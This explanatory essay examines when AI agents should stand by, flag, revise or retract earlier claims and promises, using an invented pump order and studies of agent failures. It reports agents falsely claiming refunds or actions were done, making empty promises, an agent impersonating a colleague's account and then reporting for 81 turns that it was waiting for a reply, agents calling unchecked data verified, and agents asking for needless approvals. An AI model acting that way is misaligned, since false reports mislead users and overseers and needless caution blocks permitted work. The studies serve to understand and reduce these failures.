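# When AI agents should stand by, revise or flag their earlier statements

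## What happens when an agent acts on something it said earlier

An AI agent is a language model, together with the software around it, that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and reading the results. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and buy supplies, and a single task can run for hours. During a task, an agent may tell people that a part will fit, that a refund has gone through, or that a delivery will arrive on Friday. The agent then relies on these statements in its later steps, and the people and other agents who read them use them to make decisions. When a statement comes into doubt, the agent has to decide whether to stand by it, warn somebody or retract it, and someone may already have made a payment based on it.

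### How an agent's words come back to it

The model at the centre of an agent takes in text and produces more text. *Phronix* (2026), a paper on how agents learn, describes the model as stateless because it keeps nothing from one call to the next except what the surrounding software, called the harness, puts back into its prompt. The harness assembles the input, runs whatever tool the model requests, adds the result to the input and calls the model again. *Building effective agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes this arrangement as language models using tools in a loop, with feedback from their environment.

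The *context* is the input for one call to the model. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) defines it as the sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model receives. The *context window* is the most tokens a model can accept at once. A *tool* is code that the model can call, such as a web search, a file editor or a form for placing orders. The model needs a tool to change anything outside the conversation.

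What the agent has already written is also part of its context. Once it writes that a pump fits, the next step's input includes that sentence along with the user's instructions and the search results, and the model builds on all of them. On long tasks, the sentence can remain in the context after the evidence for it is gone. When the history nears the limit of the context window, the harness has the model summarise it and starts again from the summary, which engineers call compaction. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, the company's coding agent keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs in such summaries and drops redundant tool output. Other agents write notes to a file and read them later, or hand work to sub-agents, each of which may read tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand.

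These methods save space largely by keeping conclusions and dropping the material behind them. An agent that read a datasheet in the morning may have only the conclusion "the pump fits" by the afternoon, with no record of what it was based on. Anthropic warns that aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance only becomes clear later, and the source of a claim is that kind of detail.

In a team, many more agents may rely on the same statement. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours, using one shared database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work. In an earlier project with the same goal, the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. A proof checker tested every step of the proof, so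 a false note could waste effort but could not get into the finished proof, whereas a purchasing department has no equivalent check.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that dependability is a property of the agent's whole *trajectory*, the sequence of its states, actions and observations. A retrieved statement can bring in a false assumption, which then survives in memory, passes to another agent and leads to a change in an outside system. Restoring a checkpoint (a saved copy of the agent's state) does not undo that change. In one of the paper's cases, set in a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. Logged in to the company chat as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for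 a reply. Each report relied on the agent's belief that it had asked Alex, which it never checked.

### Forty pumps

In an invented case with the same structure, an agent reads a datasheet, D1, and tells its user that pump P fits the user's system, citing D1. It then orders 40 units at $120 each, $4,800 in all, and emails a customer a delivery date. It also saves "P fits" to a memory that a second agent uses to plan the installation. At step 31, the first agent finds a newer datasheet that casts doubt on whether the pump fits.

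"P fits" is a claim about the world, so it was true or false before the agent said it, and new evidence can count for or against it at any time.

If the agent also writes to the user "I have ordered 40 units", it is reporting its own action, and such reports can be false. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed customer-service runs by eight model families. In 616 of them, about 36%, the agent closed by claiming an action that had not happened, such as a refund that did not appear in the database. The share was 45% for airline tasks and 47% for retail, but only 3% for telecom, where a simulated user could check the results independently. The models included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which newer ones have since replaced, so today's rates may differ. A doubtful report is easy to check, because the supplier's system will show whether the order was placed.

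The delivery date is a promise. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes promises from reports. A chatbot that will not run again until the user writes makes an empty promise when it says "I will remind you tomorrow", because it has no tool that could carry this out. It makes a false report when it says "Done! Reminder set" and no reminder exists. The study gave models requests of this sort, with no tools and no information about when they would run again. Four small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) made an empty promise or a false report in 45.9% of their responses, and the much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4%. The pump agent's promise has a different weakness, because the agent could deliver forty pumps on the promised date and still have ordered ones that do not fit.

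When an agent makes any of these kinds of statement, it takes on a *commitment*, which makes it answerable for defending or withdrawing a claim and for keeping or properly cancelling a promise. *Reliance* is acting, or declining to act, because one has accepted someone's statement. A customer who schedules work around the delivery date relies on it, and so does a user who stops looking for other pumps after reading "P fits". The order, the email, the memory entry and the installation plan are *dependents* of the claim because they are based on it at least partly. The user is also the agent's *principal*, the person on whose behalf and under whose authority it acts. The customer has no such authority but may have the most to lose.

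### What the agent can do with a doubtful claim

An agent *stands by* its statement "P fits" if it keeps the statement in force and continues to act on it. It *flags* the statement if it tells those concerned that the statement is in doubt but doesn't yet withdraw it, for example while it checks whether a newer datasheet conflicts with the earlier advice. It *retracts* the statement if it withdraws it without asserting the opposite. It *revises* the statement if it replaces it with a different one, such as "P does not fit" or "P fits only with an adapter". One ambiguous datasheet may be reason enough to retract, but a revision needs positive evidence for the new statement.

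An agent that says nothing about an earlier statement is in effect standing by it, because others keep acting on it. If the agent spends an hour comparing datasheets without telling anyone, the supplier packs the pumps and the second agent goes on planning.

Withdrawing the statement that led an agent to order forty pumps does not cancel the order. The agent's *record* is the account of events in its history and memory. The *world* is the files, orders, messages and other things as the agent's actions have actually left them. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) base their experiments on this distinction in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, and point out that nothing forces a record to be correct. Mismatches between the two arise even without tampering. In 393 of 1,074 runs that agents had declared finished, the world held a wrong value that a receipt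 in the agent's own history had confirmed as set.

In one experiment, researchers froze agents at 319 points where the agent had just entered a wrong value, and had another model take over. The new model got 66% of the next few entries right when given a truthful note that named the mistake and supplied the right value, against 51% with a note that carried no information. Much of that gain came from having the answer. But when the researchers rewrote the history to show the agent entering the right value, while leaving the wrong one in place in the world, the new model got only 44% right, compared with 50% when they left the history unchanged. The pump agent might likewise be tempted to change "P fits" to "P does not fit" in memory and carry on, but a later reader of that memory would then have no reason to suspect that forty units of P were on their way.

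### Why "always correct errors" does not settle the case

At step 31 the agent does not know that it has made an error, so it cannot simply follow a rule to always correct its errors. It has two datasheets that seem to disagree. The newer one may contain a misprint or describe a different version of P from the one on order. The agent may also have misread it.

Acting on a mistaken doubt can also do damage. Pakhomov and colleagues also had models continue after a successful database write, but replaced the confirmation in the history with a message that the write had failed and no data had changed. In the tasks where the write had added a row, claude-sonnet-5 added the row again in 51% of runs, compared with 4% when it saw the true confirmation. Repeating the write was reasonable given such an explicit message, but checking the database would have prevented the duplicate. An agent that wrongly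 came to believe its pump order had failed could likewise repeat the order and end up with 80 pumps and a bill for $9,600.

By step 31, other people may also have acted on what the agent said. The customer has the delivery date. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, hold that an agent owes a promise to a particular person, and that only that person, someone they name, or someone authorised by the operator's policy can release the agent from it. Rank alone is not enough. On this view, the agent is still bound by the delivery date if it changes its mind about P, and the customer's colleague cannot release it without such authorisation. The problem with the second agent is more mechanical, because changing the memory entry does not change a plan that agent has already made from the old one.

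The agent cannot reverse some of these actions. It cannot unsend the email, and the supplier decides whether to accept a cancellation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) advises developers to give agents a way to pause for human confirmation before irreversible actions in high-stakes work. That is good advice before the agent places the order, but by step 31 it is too late. The agent's remaining option is *compensation*, a new action that offsets an earlier one it cannot simply undo, such as sending the pumps back or writing to the customer again with a new date. Restoring the agent to a checkpoint does not cancel the order, and it may make things worse because, as Wang and colleagues note, a restored agent can repeat actions it has already carried out, including payments.

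Even a correction that is right takes up the reader's time, and a user who gets a warning at every passing doubt will probably start to skip them, including the one about a $4,800 order. The evidence so far is more about caution in general than about corrections. Tang and colleagues instructed models to call the right tool or say no. This removed most of the faulty promises and reports, but of the three remedies they tried, it also led to the most refusals of requests that the models could have carried out. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers, lists agents that ask for approvals they do not need, or hold back routine work, among the problems to look out for. This is a reason to reserve corrections for errors that are *material*, meaning important enough that a reasonable person relying on the statement would want to know. A misspelt product name in the order confirmation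 is usually not material, unlike a pump that does not fit.

Developers have published general principles, but there is no agreed norm yet for an agent in this position. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, lists ways to reduce the impact of errors, including controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty and giving users what they need to make their own decisions (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that the company expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects. Two people who accept all of this could still disagree about whether the agent should cancel the pump order at step 31, put it on hold, or let it run while the agent checks.

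Wei and colleagues found the same gap in a narrower case. They write that whether a manager may cancel a subordinate's request "has no single answer" when the operator has set no policy, and they left most such cases out of their scoring. When they added a one-paragraph policy, the share of cases that gpt-6.1-sol, the best of their six models, handled correctly rose from 50% to 81%. Strong models may therefore fail partly because nobody has written the rule down. The smaller models kept carrying out promises after the right person had cancelled them, with or without the policy. Less is known about agents that deal with one another as peers. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) says that "we know very little" about how they behave in complex real settings.

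An answer therefore has to draw on several literatures, most of them about human speakers. Philosophers have asked what a person commits to by asserting or promising something. Logicians have studied how to give up one belief without disrupting the rest, and theorists of planning have studied when to reconsider an intention. Courts, auditors, scientific journals and newspapers have rules for correcting a statement after others have relied on it. Research on *corrigibility*, an agent's disposition to accept being stopped, corrected or changed by those responsible for it, bears on what should happen when a promise to a customer conflicts with an order from the user. The human rules mostly depend on speakers remembering why they said something and readers being able to wait a day or two for a correction. But the pump agent may no longer have D1 in its context, and the second agent may read "P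 fits" again within a minute.

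## What a statement commits its speaker to

Philosophers describe a claim either by the belief it expresses or by what its speaker owes other people afterwards. For an agent, it is easier to start with what the speaker owes, because anyone can read what the pump agent wrote, while people still disagree about whether a language model believes anything.

### A public list of what each party has said

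The philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed a simple model of this kind in *Fallacies* (1970). Each party to a conversation has a *commitment store*, a public list of the statements that the party has made or accepted. A party can remove a statement from its own list with a move called "No commitment". *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion* (Krabbe, 1999) describes a further move, "Resolve", for cases where a speaker's list contains both a statement and its negation. Once the other party points out the contradiction, the speaker has to give up one of the two. The pump agent would face this demand if it told the user in the morning that P fits and in the afternoon that it doesn't.

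Hamblin did not mean the list as an account of what anyone believes. Parsons and Sklar, in *How agents alter their beliefs after an argumentation-based dialogue*, also distinguish a software agent's list from its beliefs. Their earlier work assumed that the agent's beliefs stayed fixed while the list changed with each utterance, but they came to think this assumption too rigid. A language-model agent's list can also outlast its memory, because the user can still ask the agent to defend "P fits" after compaction has removed the evidence.

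### What else has to go

In Hamblin's model the parties can retract almost anything at any time. An argument can't settle anything if one side grants a premise, waits for the conclusion and then takes the premise back. But if a speaker never retracts, no argument can change that speaker's position. Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe looked for rules between these extremes in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), which Krabbe's paper restates and extends.

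Their rules depend on the kind of commitment. A speaker who *asserts* something must defend it when asked, whereas a speaker who *concedes* it lets the other side use it in argument but does not have to defend it. If the user writes "assume the pipe is 50 mm wide" and the agent agrees, the user cannot later demand the agent's evidence for the width. A speaker can drop some concessions easily. Others are presumptions, which a speaker can drop only by giving a reason. A few hold for the whole conversation, and dropping one of these amounts to ending the conversation.

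A speaker may withdraw an assertion without giving a reason, since withdrawing is already a concession to the other side. But withdrawing one statement also removes others. Suppose the agent argued that P fits because D1 lists a 50 mm flange and D1 is the current datasheet. If it withdraws "D1 is current", the flange reading no longer supports the conclusion, so the agent loses that reason too, along with anything it had offered to show that D1 was current. Krabbe calls this *internal stability adjustment*. "P fits" stays on the agent's list without support, and the agent can either find a new argument for it or withdraw it as well.

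In a note added after a comment by Chris Reed, Krabbe limits the rule to reasons that work only together. If the user's engineer had measured the flange separately, that measurement would still count. A matching rule, *external stability adjustment*, applies to the listener. To decline the conclusion, a user who accepted every premise of the agent's argument must also reject at least one premise and some part of any argument that supported that premise.

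The agent can use these rules to identify which of its other statements to re-examine at step 31. They don't help with the pump order, because a purchase is not a premise in an argument. Krabbe also expects how strict the rules on retraction should be to vary with the type of dialogue. They should be fairly permissive when people are deliberating about what to do and tough in an inquiry. "P fits" may have started as a suggestion while the user was comparing pumps, but by the time the agent had spent $4,800 relying on it, a casual retraction would have been out of place.

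### A licence to repeat

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Robert Brandom argues that a speaker who asserts something takes responsibility for justifying it if challenged, and also licenses others to repeat it on the speaker's authority. Someone who repeats it and is challenged can refer the challenger back to the original speaker.

The second agent uses "P fits" in this way when it plans the installation. If a fitter asks why the plan specifies P, the second agent can refer the fitter to the first, which can cite D1. But if compaction has left the first agent with only its conclusion, both agents are relying on a justification that neither can produce. The licence also lasts until the second agent learns that the first has withdrawn the claim.

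### Annulling, retracting and amending

In *Actually, Scratch That!*, Caponetto includes this licence among the effects of an assertion and asks how a speaker can end those effects. She distinguishes three ways of undoing what one has said.

*Annulment* establishes that an act never took effect. A court that annuls a marriage conducted by a fake priest declares that there never was a marriage, even if the couple lived as married for years. An agent's promise might be open to annulment if the agent had no authority to make it, though the law would decide whether a customer who relied on the promise must accept that. *Retraction* ends the effects of an act that did take place. *Amendment* keeps the act but changes its content or its force, as when a witness says a woman "clung on to me" and then corrects this to "collapsed on me". Changing "P fits" to "P fits with an adapter" amends the content,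 which is one form of revising. Changing it to "P probably fits" weakens the force, which is close to flagging.

A retraction takes effect only from the moment the agent makes it. The agent no longer has to defend "P fits", and the user may no longer quote it. But the statement was still in force until then, and retracting it doesn't undo its effects, such as the order for forty pumps.

On Caponetto's account, a retraction succeeds only if the relevant audience recognises that the speaker is retracting. A person who promised someone a lift from the airport cannot take the promise back by muttering on the sofa. Likewise, an agent that edits "P fits" in its own memory has not retracted it as far as the user is concerned. A speaker also cannot retract a statement by denying having made it. Retracting involves admitting that the words were one's own, and saying "I never said that" is an attempt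 to escape responsibility for them.

Speakers can retract only their own acts. This seems to be a problem for agents, since a different model may take over halfway through a task. Caponetto's treatment of organisations suggests a solution. In 2018 Amnesty International withdrew an award it had given Aung San Suu Kyi in 2009. Kumi Naidoo, the secretary general who signed the letter of withdrawal, had not held that office in 2009, but Amnesty was the speaker both times. Similarly, if two models write on behalf of the same firm, the newer one can withdraw what the older one wrote, provided it has some record of it.

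### Whether a speaker must withdraw a false claim

Nothing so far obliges the agent to retract a claim, but the philosopher John MacFarlane proposes such a duty. Under his rule, a speaker who considers an earlier claim again on a later occasion must retract it if it is not true as assessed from that later occasion. Marques (2024) quotes and criticises this rule in *Falsity and Retraction*.

The difference between the two occasions matters little for "P fits", since the flange did not change size between the morning and step 31. It matters more for "P might fit", which a cautious agent could write often. Suppose D1 left open whether P fits, and a later datasheet rules P out. On the usual view, called contextualism, the sentence described what was possible given the information relevant when the agent wrote it, so it can have been true then and need no withdrawal now. On MacFarlane's view,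 the sentence is false as assessed from the afternoon, and the agent has to take it back.

Marques objects that even if speakers must withdraw false claims, a withdrawn claim need not have been false. Someone who mentions a petrol station around the corner may take it back on realising that the listener will expect the station to be open. She also tests whether ordinary speakers recognise the supposed duty, mainly with an example in which Sally says that Joe might be in Boston and George replies that he saw Joe in the hall five minutes ago. Marques reports that Knobe and Yalcin (2014) had already given this case to American participants, who could find it appropriate for Sally to take her words back without judging them false. In separate experiments, Marques asked English speakers in North America and Spanish speakers in Spain whether Sally was *required* to take them back, and the participants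 did not agree that she was.

Markus Kneer reached the same result independently. Kneer and Marsili review such experiments in *The truth about assertion and retraction* and conclude that people do not require speakers to retract statements that are false when reassessed. In *Retractions*, Marques (2018) also rejects the idea that a duty to retract is part of what makes something an assertion, the way the rules of chess make a game chess.

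This is fairly good evidence against a general duty to take back whatever turns out to be untrue, but weak evidence about the pump agent. Nobody in the Boston story has relied on the remark, and the participants were judging a passing comment with "might" in it. If the duty comes from reliance, we would expect people to excuse Sally but still want a correction from an agent whose claim led to a $4,800 order. The petrol station example also shows that a correction can be due when the words were accurate. Even if "P fits the flange" is true, the agent should take it back or add to it if the user wrongly understood it to mean that P will work in the system.

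Whether the agent was at fault in the morning is a separate question. The philosopher John Turri asked people about Maria, who believes she owns a certain Rolex because her inventory wrongly lists it. Most said she should not tell a guest that she owns it, which suggests that a false claim breaks the rules of assertion even when the speaker has good grounds for it. From the wider evidence, Kneer and Marsili conclude instead that an assertion's success depends on whether it is true, but that a speaker can be entitled to make one that turns out false. Caponetto likewise points out that a speaker can retract a statement without admitting fault. If they are right, the agent can withdraw "P fits" without first working out whether it was careless to trust D1.

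### Promises and the losses they cause

A speaker can withdraw a claim without anyone else's agreement, and new evidence can be enough reason to do so. A promise is harder to withdraw, and an agent that promised to finish a task by Friday is still bound by that promise after it learns that it can't meet the deadline.

Caponetto adds that a promise expires once the speaker has kept it, whereas a claim stays open to challenge indefinitely. Someone who takes back a promise must arguably give reasons, and sometimes the other party must also agree, as a queen would have to release a knight from an oath of loyalty. Bussière-Caraes, Incurvati and colleagues (2024), in *Nevermind*, go further and treat every retraction as a proposal that the hearers can reject. This account works well for the delivery date but less well for the claim "P fits", because a user can object to the agent's change of mind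 but can hardly make it keep vouching for a pump it now doubts.

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) explains why promises are binding by looking at what happens to people who rely on them. Two of his principles apply to the delivery date, and they require different things.

Scanlon's principle of *loss prevention* applies when a speaker has intentionally or negligently led someone to expect that the speaker will do something, and has good reason to believe that this person will suffer a significant loss if the speaker doesn't do it. The speaker must then take reasonable steps to prevent the loss. It may be enough to warn the person in time, compensate them, or do what they expect.

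*Fidelity* is stricter and applies to fewer cases. It applies when the speaker has voluntarily led another person to expect that the speaker will do something unless that person consents to its not being done. The speaker must have known that the other person wanted this assurance and acted in order to give it, and both people must know all of this and know that the other knows it. The speaker then has a duty to do the thing unless the other person consents otherwise or some special justification applies. Giving a warning does not satisfy this duty.

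Which principle applies to the email depends on how the customer and the agent worded their messages. If the agent wrote "we expect the pumps on Friday" and the customer began to plan around it, a message on Tuesday saying that Friday is now doubtful would probably satisfy loss prevention. But if the customer wrote "I'm about to hire a crane for Friday, can I count on you?" and the agent answered yes, the customer has a claim to the delivery itself. Somebody must either get suitable pumps there on Friday or get the customer's consent to another day. Telling the customer early is still better than telling them late, but it doesn't cancel the promise.

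Both of Scanlon's principles concern expectations about what the speaker will do, so their wording doesn't cover a claim like "P fits". The reason behind loss prevention still applies. A user who buys the wrong pumps on the agent's advice loses money, as does a customer who pays for an idle crane, and a timely warning from the speaker could prevent either loss. Fidelity has no obvious counterpart for claims, since no speaker can make P fit by trying harder.

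### The delivery email in formal terms

Software needs a more explicit version if it is to keep track of such duties. The computer scientist Munindar Singh represents a commitment as C(debtor, creditor, condition, result), which means that the debtor owes the creditor the result if the condition comes about. Suppose the email read, "If you clear the plant room by Thursday, forty pumps will arrive on Friday." Assuming for now that the agent writes for the user's firm, sending it creates:

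C(firm, customer, room clear by Thursday, forty pumps delivered on Friday)

Once the customer clears the room, the condition holds and the firm owes the delivery outright. Singh defines six operations on a commitment:

| Operation | Who performs it | In the pump case |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Debtor | The firm's agent sends the email |
| Discharge | Debtor | Forty pumps arrive on Friday |
| Cancel | Debtor | The firm writes on Wednesday that it will not deliver |
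| Release | Creditor | The customer writes that Friday no longer matters |
| Delegate | Debtor | A distributor takes over the delivery and becomes the debtor |
| Assign | Creditor | The customer sells the building, and the buyer becomes the creditor |

Cancelling and releasing both end the commitment, but only a release means the customer has given up the claim. In Singh's approach, further commitments can govern a cancellation. For example, one might require a debtor who cancels to pay for the crane. If an agent logs both cancellations and releases as "commitment closed", it can't tell from the log whether the firm still owes the customer anything.

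The notation also shows two problems at step 31. First, the result in the commitment specifies only the number of pumps and the day, so forty pumps that do not fit would discharge it. If the customer understood the email to mean pumps that work, the entry in the agent's log is too narrow. Second, retracting "P fits" is not one of the six operations, so it does not change the commitment to the customer.

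### Whether an agent can be the one who is committed

Treating the firm as the debtor assumed that the agent cannot be one. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) support that assumption in *AI assertion*, where they argue that an entity can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and those it deals with can sanction it for getting things wrong. A language model trained only to predict text lacks the descriptive function. Further training for correctness may supply it, but in their view the model still cannot be sanctioned.

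Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, break that test into three parts. The people who deal with a speaker must be able to track its credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for it. Users can track how reliable a chatbot is, and training on human ratings may make the model sensitive to their judgments. But Butlin and Viebahn deny that a model has interests that a loss of credibility could damage. They compare the model to a thermometer with a button for reporting bad readings, which recalibrates itself after enough presses. The thermometer responds to complaints, but nobody would say that it asserts a temperature or that pressing the button punishes it.

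On this view the agent has no duty to defend "P fits" and no promise to keep. The only remaining duties belong to the people around it. If a shop's thermometer reads two degrees too low, the shopkeeper has to take it down and warn anyone who relied on the readings. Similarly, a firm that gives an agent its email account and lets it quote delivery dates has led customers to expect deliveries, so loss prevention still applies to the firm.

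Williams and Bayne accept much of the objection but draw a milder conclusion. They compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today. She has some of the abilities that assertion requires and others only in part, so they call what she does *proto-assertion*. Chatbots have a different mix of partial abilities. They can often give reasons for a claim, avoid immediately contradicting it, and withdraw it when someone shows that it lacks support. Williams and Bayne also cite experiments that suggest models have states at least somewhat like beliefs. Researchers found directions in a model's internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true, and could make the model treat false statements as true by shifting its activity along them.

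If the agent is a proto-asserter, users can hold it to norms about what it does after making a statement. It should explain "P fits" when asked, and retract it if the evidence fails. Norms that rely on blame or payment have less effect, since the agent has no money to pay for the customer's crane, and it may not matter to the agent that the customer trusts it less.

The remaining candidate for the speaker is the operator, the firm that deploys the agent. Williams and Bayne trace this idea to Nickel, who described a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour and is responsible for what she says. Courts have begun to reason similarly. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, ordered a cosmetic surgery clinic to stop its chatbot from making false statements about two doctors' qualifications. Eckert (2026), in *Liability for AI*, describes the judgment as not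 yet final. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the court rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party, in line with a Canadian decision of 2024.

Williams and Bayne doubt that chatbots in general can be understood as proxies speaking for a principal. When someone asks a general-purpose chatbot about history, there is no obvious principal behind the answer, since nobody chose or endorsed it. They add a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn. A proxy who only reads out a script asserts nothing, while a proxy with freedom to interpret needs the abilities that chatbots may or may not have, which is the point in dispute. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* likewise argues that treating the chatbot as a proxy leaves nobody answerable for some of its statements. The paper concludes that either chatbots do not really speak or people will have to widen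 their notion of responsibility.

These objections are weaker in the case of the delivery email. The firm gave the agent an address, a customer and a reason to write, and the customer took the message to come from the firm. The norms of promising can therefore all still apply, with the firm bound by the promise. On Caponetto's condition that speakers can retract only their own acts, the agent can withdraw the delivery date only if the firm has authorised it to do so. If a firm lets an agent make promises but not withdraw them, and names nobody else to handle changes, its customers have no one who can renegotiate the promise with them.

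Responsibility for "P fits" is harder to assign. The agent said it to the user, who is its principal, so treating the principal as the real speaker would mean the user had made the claim to himself. The firm that sold the agent might be responsible instead, though it never saw D1 and may not know that pumps were involved. The proto-assertion view is probably more useful for advice given to the principal, since under it the user at least knows what to expect from the agent itself.

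How this dispute is resolved matters less for the customer. Even if the agent owes nobody anything, the firm owes the customer a warning once it has good reason to expect a loss. At step 31 only the agent has read both datasheets, so the firm needs the agent to report any doubt it has.

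## How an early error spreads through later steps

If "P fits" is false, the pump agent has been relying on a false claim since the morning. It kept the claim in its context, saved it to memory, placed an order based on it, and passed it to a second agent.

Wang and colleagues borrow three terms from dependable systems engineering to describe how agents go wrong. A *fault* is the possible cause of an error, an *error* is a deviation in the system's state, and a *failure* occurs when the system doesn't deliver what it was meant to. If the agent misread D1, the misreading is the fault, the false entry "P fits" is the error, and the delivery of forty unusable pumps is the failure. An agent that removes the error in time can still avoid the failure.

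### Ninety-five failed runs

Wang and colleagues at Villanova University traced errors through 95 failed runs by teams of agents built on six systems. Eighty-eight of the runs came from Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts at research questions, and seven came from another collection. A separate instance of Anthropic's Claude read all of each run and completed a 38-field form, following a written protocol. It looked for the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure, then recorded where the error spread, what contradicted it and how the agents responded. Claude had to cite a specific step for every answer about timing so that readers could check it.

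In the Who&When runs, the median error occurred 18% of the way through, or at about step 6 of a 33-step run. The failure became visible a median of another 67% of the run later. In 42% of the 95 runs, the error was a wrong decision that an agent made despite having adequate information. In 26%, an agent fabricated something, such as the result of a lookup it had never performed, and in 11% it misread or dropped something it had observed. Agents kept the error and used it again in 74 runs.

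In 68 runs (72%), evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure did. In 88% of those, the evidence was in an agent's input, but no agent acted on it. Agents never mentioned it in 41 runs, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 31% of runs. Agents often responded by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the error, and only four partly removed it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. The pump agent would do the same if it heard that the flange leaked and ordered new gaskets while still believing that P fits.

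The finding that no response removed the error is less surprising given that the sample contained only failed runs. If agents had removed an error in time, the run might well have succeeded and been left out. The study therefore describes how failures unfold but can't measure how often agents correct themselves. Looking for the earliest fault also favours early entry points. People had already marked the decisive mistake in each Who&When run, and Claude's choice was within one step of theirs in 52 of the 88 runs. It was earlier than theirs in 37 runs and later in 11. Wang and colleagues have not yet had people fill in the same forms for comparison.

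Early mistakes played a smaller role in a larger sample. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) classified 3,211 failed runs in which agents exchanged answers over several rounds, on subjects including medicine, coding and finance. Failed corrections and bad group decisions outweighed isolated first-round mistakes, and many problems began only after the agents had seen one another's answers. The two studies are compatible if an early mistake usually leads to failure only when later attempts to correct it go wrong.

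### The arithmetic of long tasks

A common way to estimate success on long tasks assumes that each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all N steps succeed is then p^N. At 99% per step, all 100 steps of a task succeed only about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37).

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the length H of a task that a model completes with probability s:

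H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance on a task of about 693 steps, so raising per-step accuracy by less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times longer.

The calculation assumes that a single error ruins the task and that an error at one step doesn't affect the chance of another. Neither assumption holds for agents, so the true success rate can be higher or lower than 37%. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors in 100 runs of 100 steps each, which is 99% accuracy per step. If all the errors fall in ten difficult runs, the other 90 runs finish without any. But a 99% figure measured on short tasks may be too high for long ones if accuracy falls during a run.

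Agents also recover from some of their errors. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents that operated websites and desktop programs, and found that the agents resolved 725 of them without outside help. Language models proposed the labels, and three researchers checked every one. The agents recovered from 55% of their errors on desktop and browser tasks and 33% on a separate set of web tasks. On the first set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 46% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 66%. Half of the recoveries took at most two steps on the first set and three on the second, although one took 78.

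In one of these cases, an agent looking for flights typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. The next screen made the mistake obvious, so the agent noticed it one step later and was back on the airline's site within four. Nothing reveals a false belief about a flange until somebody tries to fit the pump, so agents could recover from an error like "P fits" much less often.

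Partial recovery also seems to help little. Duan and colleagues found that agents completed the task in 60% of the runs where they recovered from every error, compared with 18% where they recovered from only some and 21% where they recovered from none. Easier tasks probably account for part of the gap, since they make both recovery and completion more likely.

Wang and colleagues use a simple model, with numbers chosen for illustration, to show how much recovering from errors can matter. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If agents never remove errors, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If they have a 25% chance of removing an error at each step, about 60% survive.

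### When a model reads its own mistakes

Past errors can also make new ones more likely, an effect that Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. They tested it with a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. The model received a list pairing five-letter words with numbers. On each turn, it saw one word and had to add that word's number to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100.

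The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the model became. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so the drop in accuracy came from new mistakes rather than old ones carried forward. Larger models did better with long histories, but the effect persisted in models with over 200 billion parameters. A possible explanation is that training teaches a model to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a series of wrong sums is most likely to continue with another wrong sum. Muru Zhang and colleagues had described earlier, in 2023, how one hallucination can lead a language model to produce more.

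Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have directed these models towards getting the task right. The models' earlier reasoning was also absent from their context, which may have reduced the influence of past turns. Most leading models now reason before they answer, so an earlier slip may not make the pump agent more careless. But the agent can still reach the wrong order by reasoning correctly from its mistaken claim that "P fits".

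The evidence is less clear outside this laboratory task. Sinha and colleagues reviewed failures that other researchers had annotated on three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of them resembled self-conditioning. Wang and colleagues point out that in such data, a hard task can cause both the first error and the next. They also cite an analysis that compared runs of the same tasks by the same models. It found that after a tool call departed from the usual path, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it too.

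Newer models remain sensitive to what their history contains. In experiments that included gpt-5.5 and claude-sonnet-5, Pakhomov and colleagues varied how the history described a single error, whereas Sinha's test varied the number of errors. When Pakhomov's team rewrote the history to hide a wrong entry, nearly two thirds of the resulting loss in accuracy was in entries they had not edited. They have no explanation for this. In a separate test, a note that identified the wrong entry without giving the right value had no clear effect.

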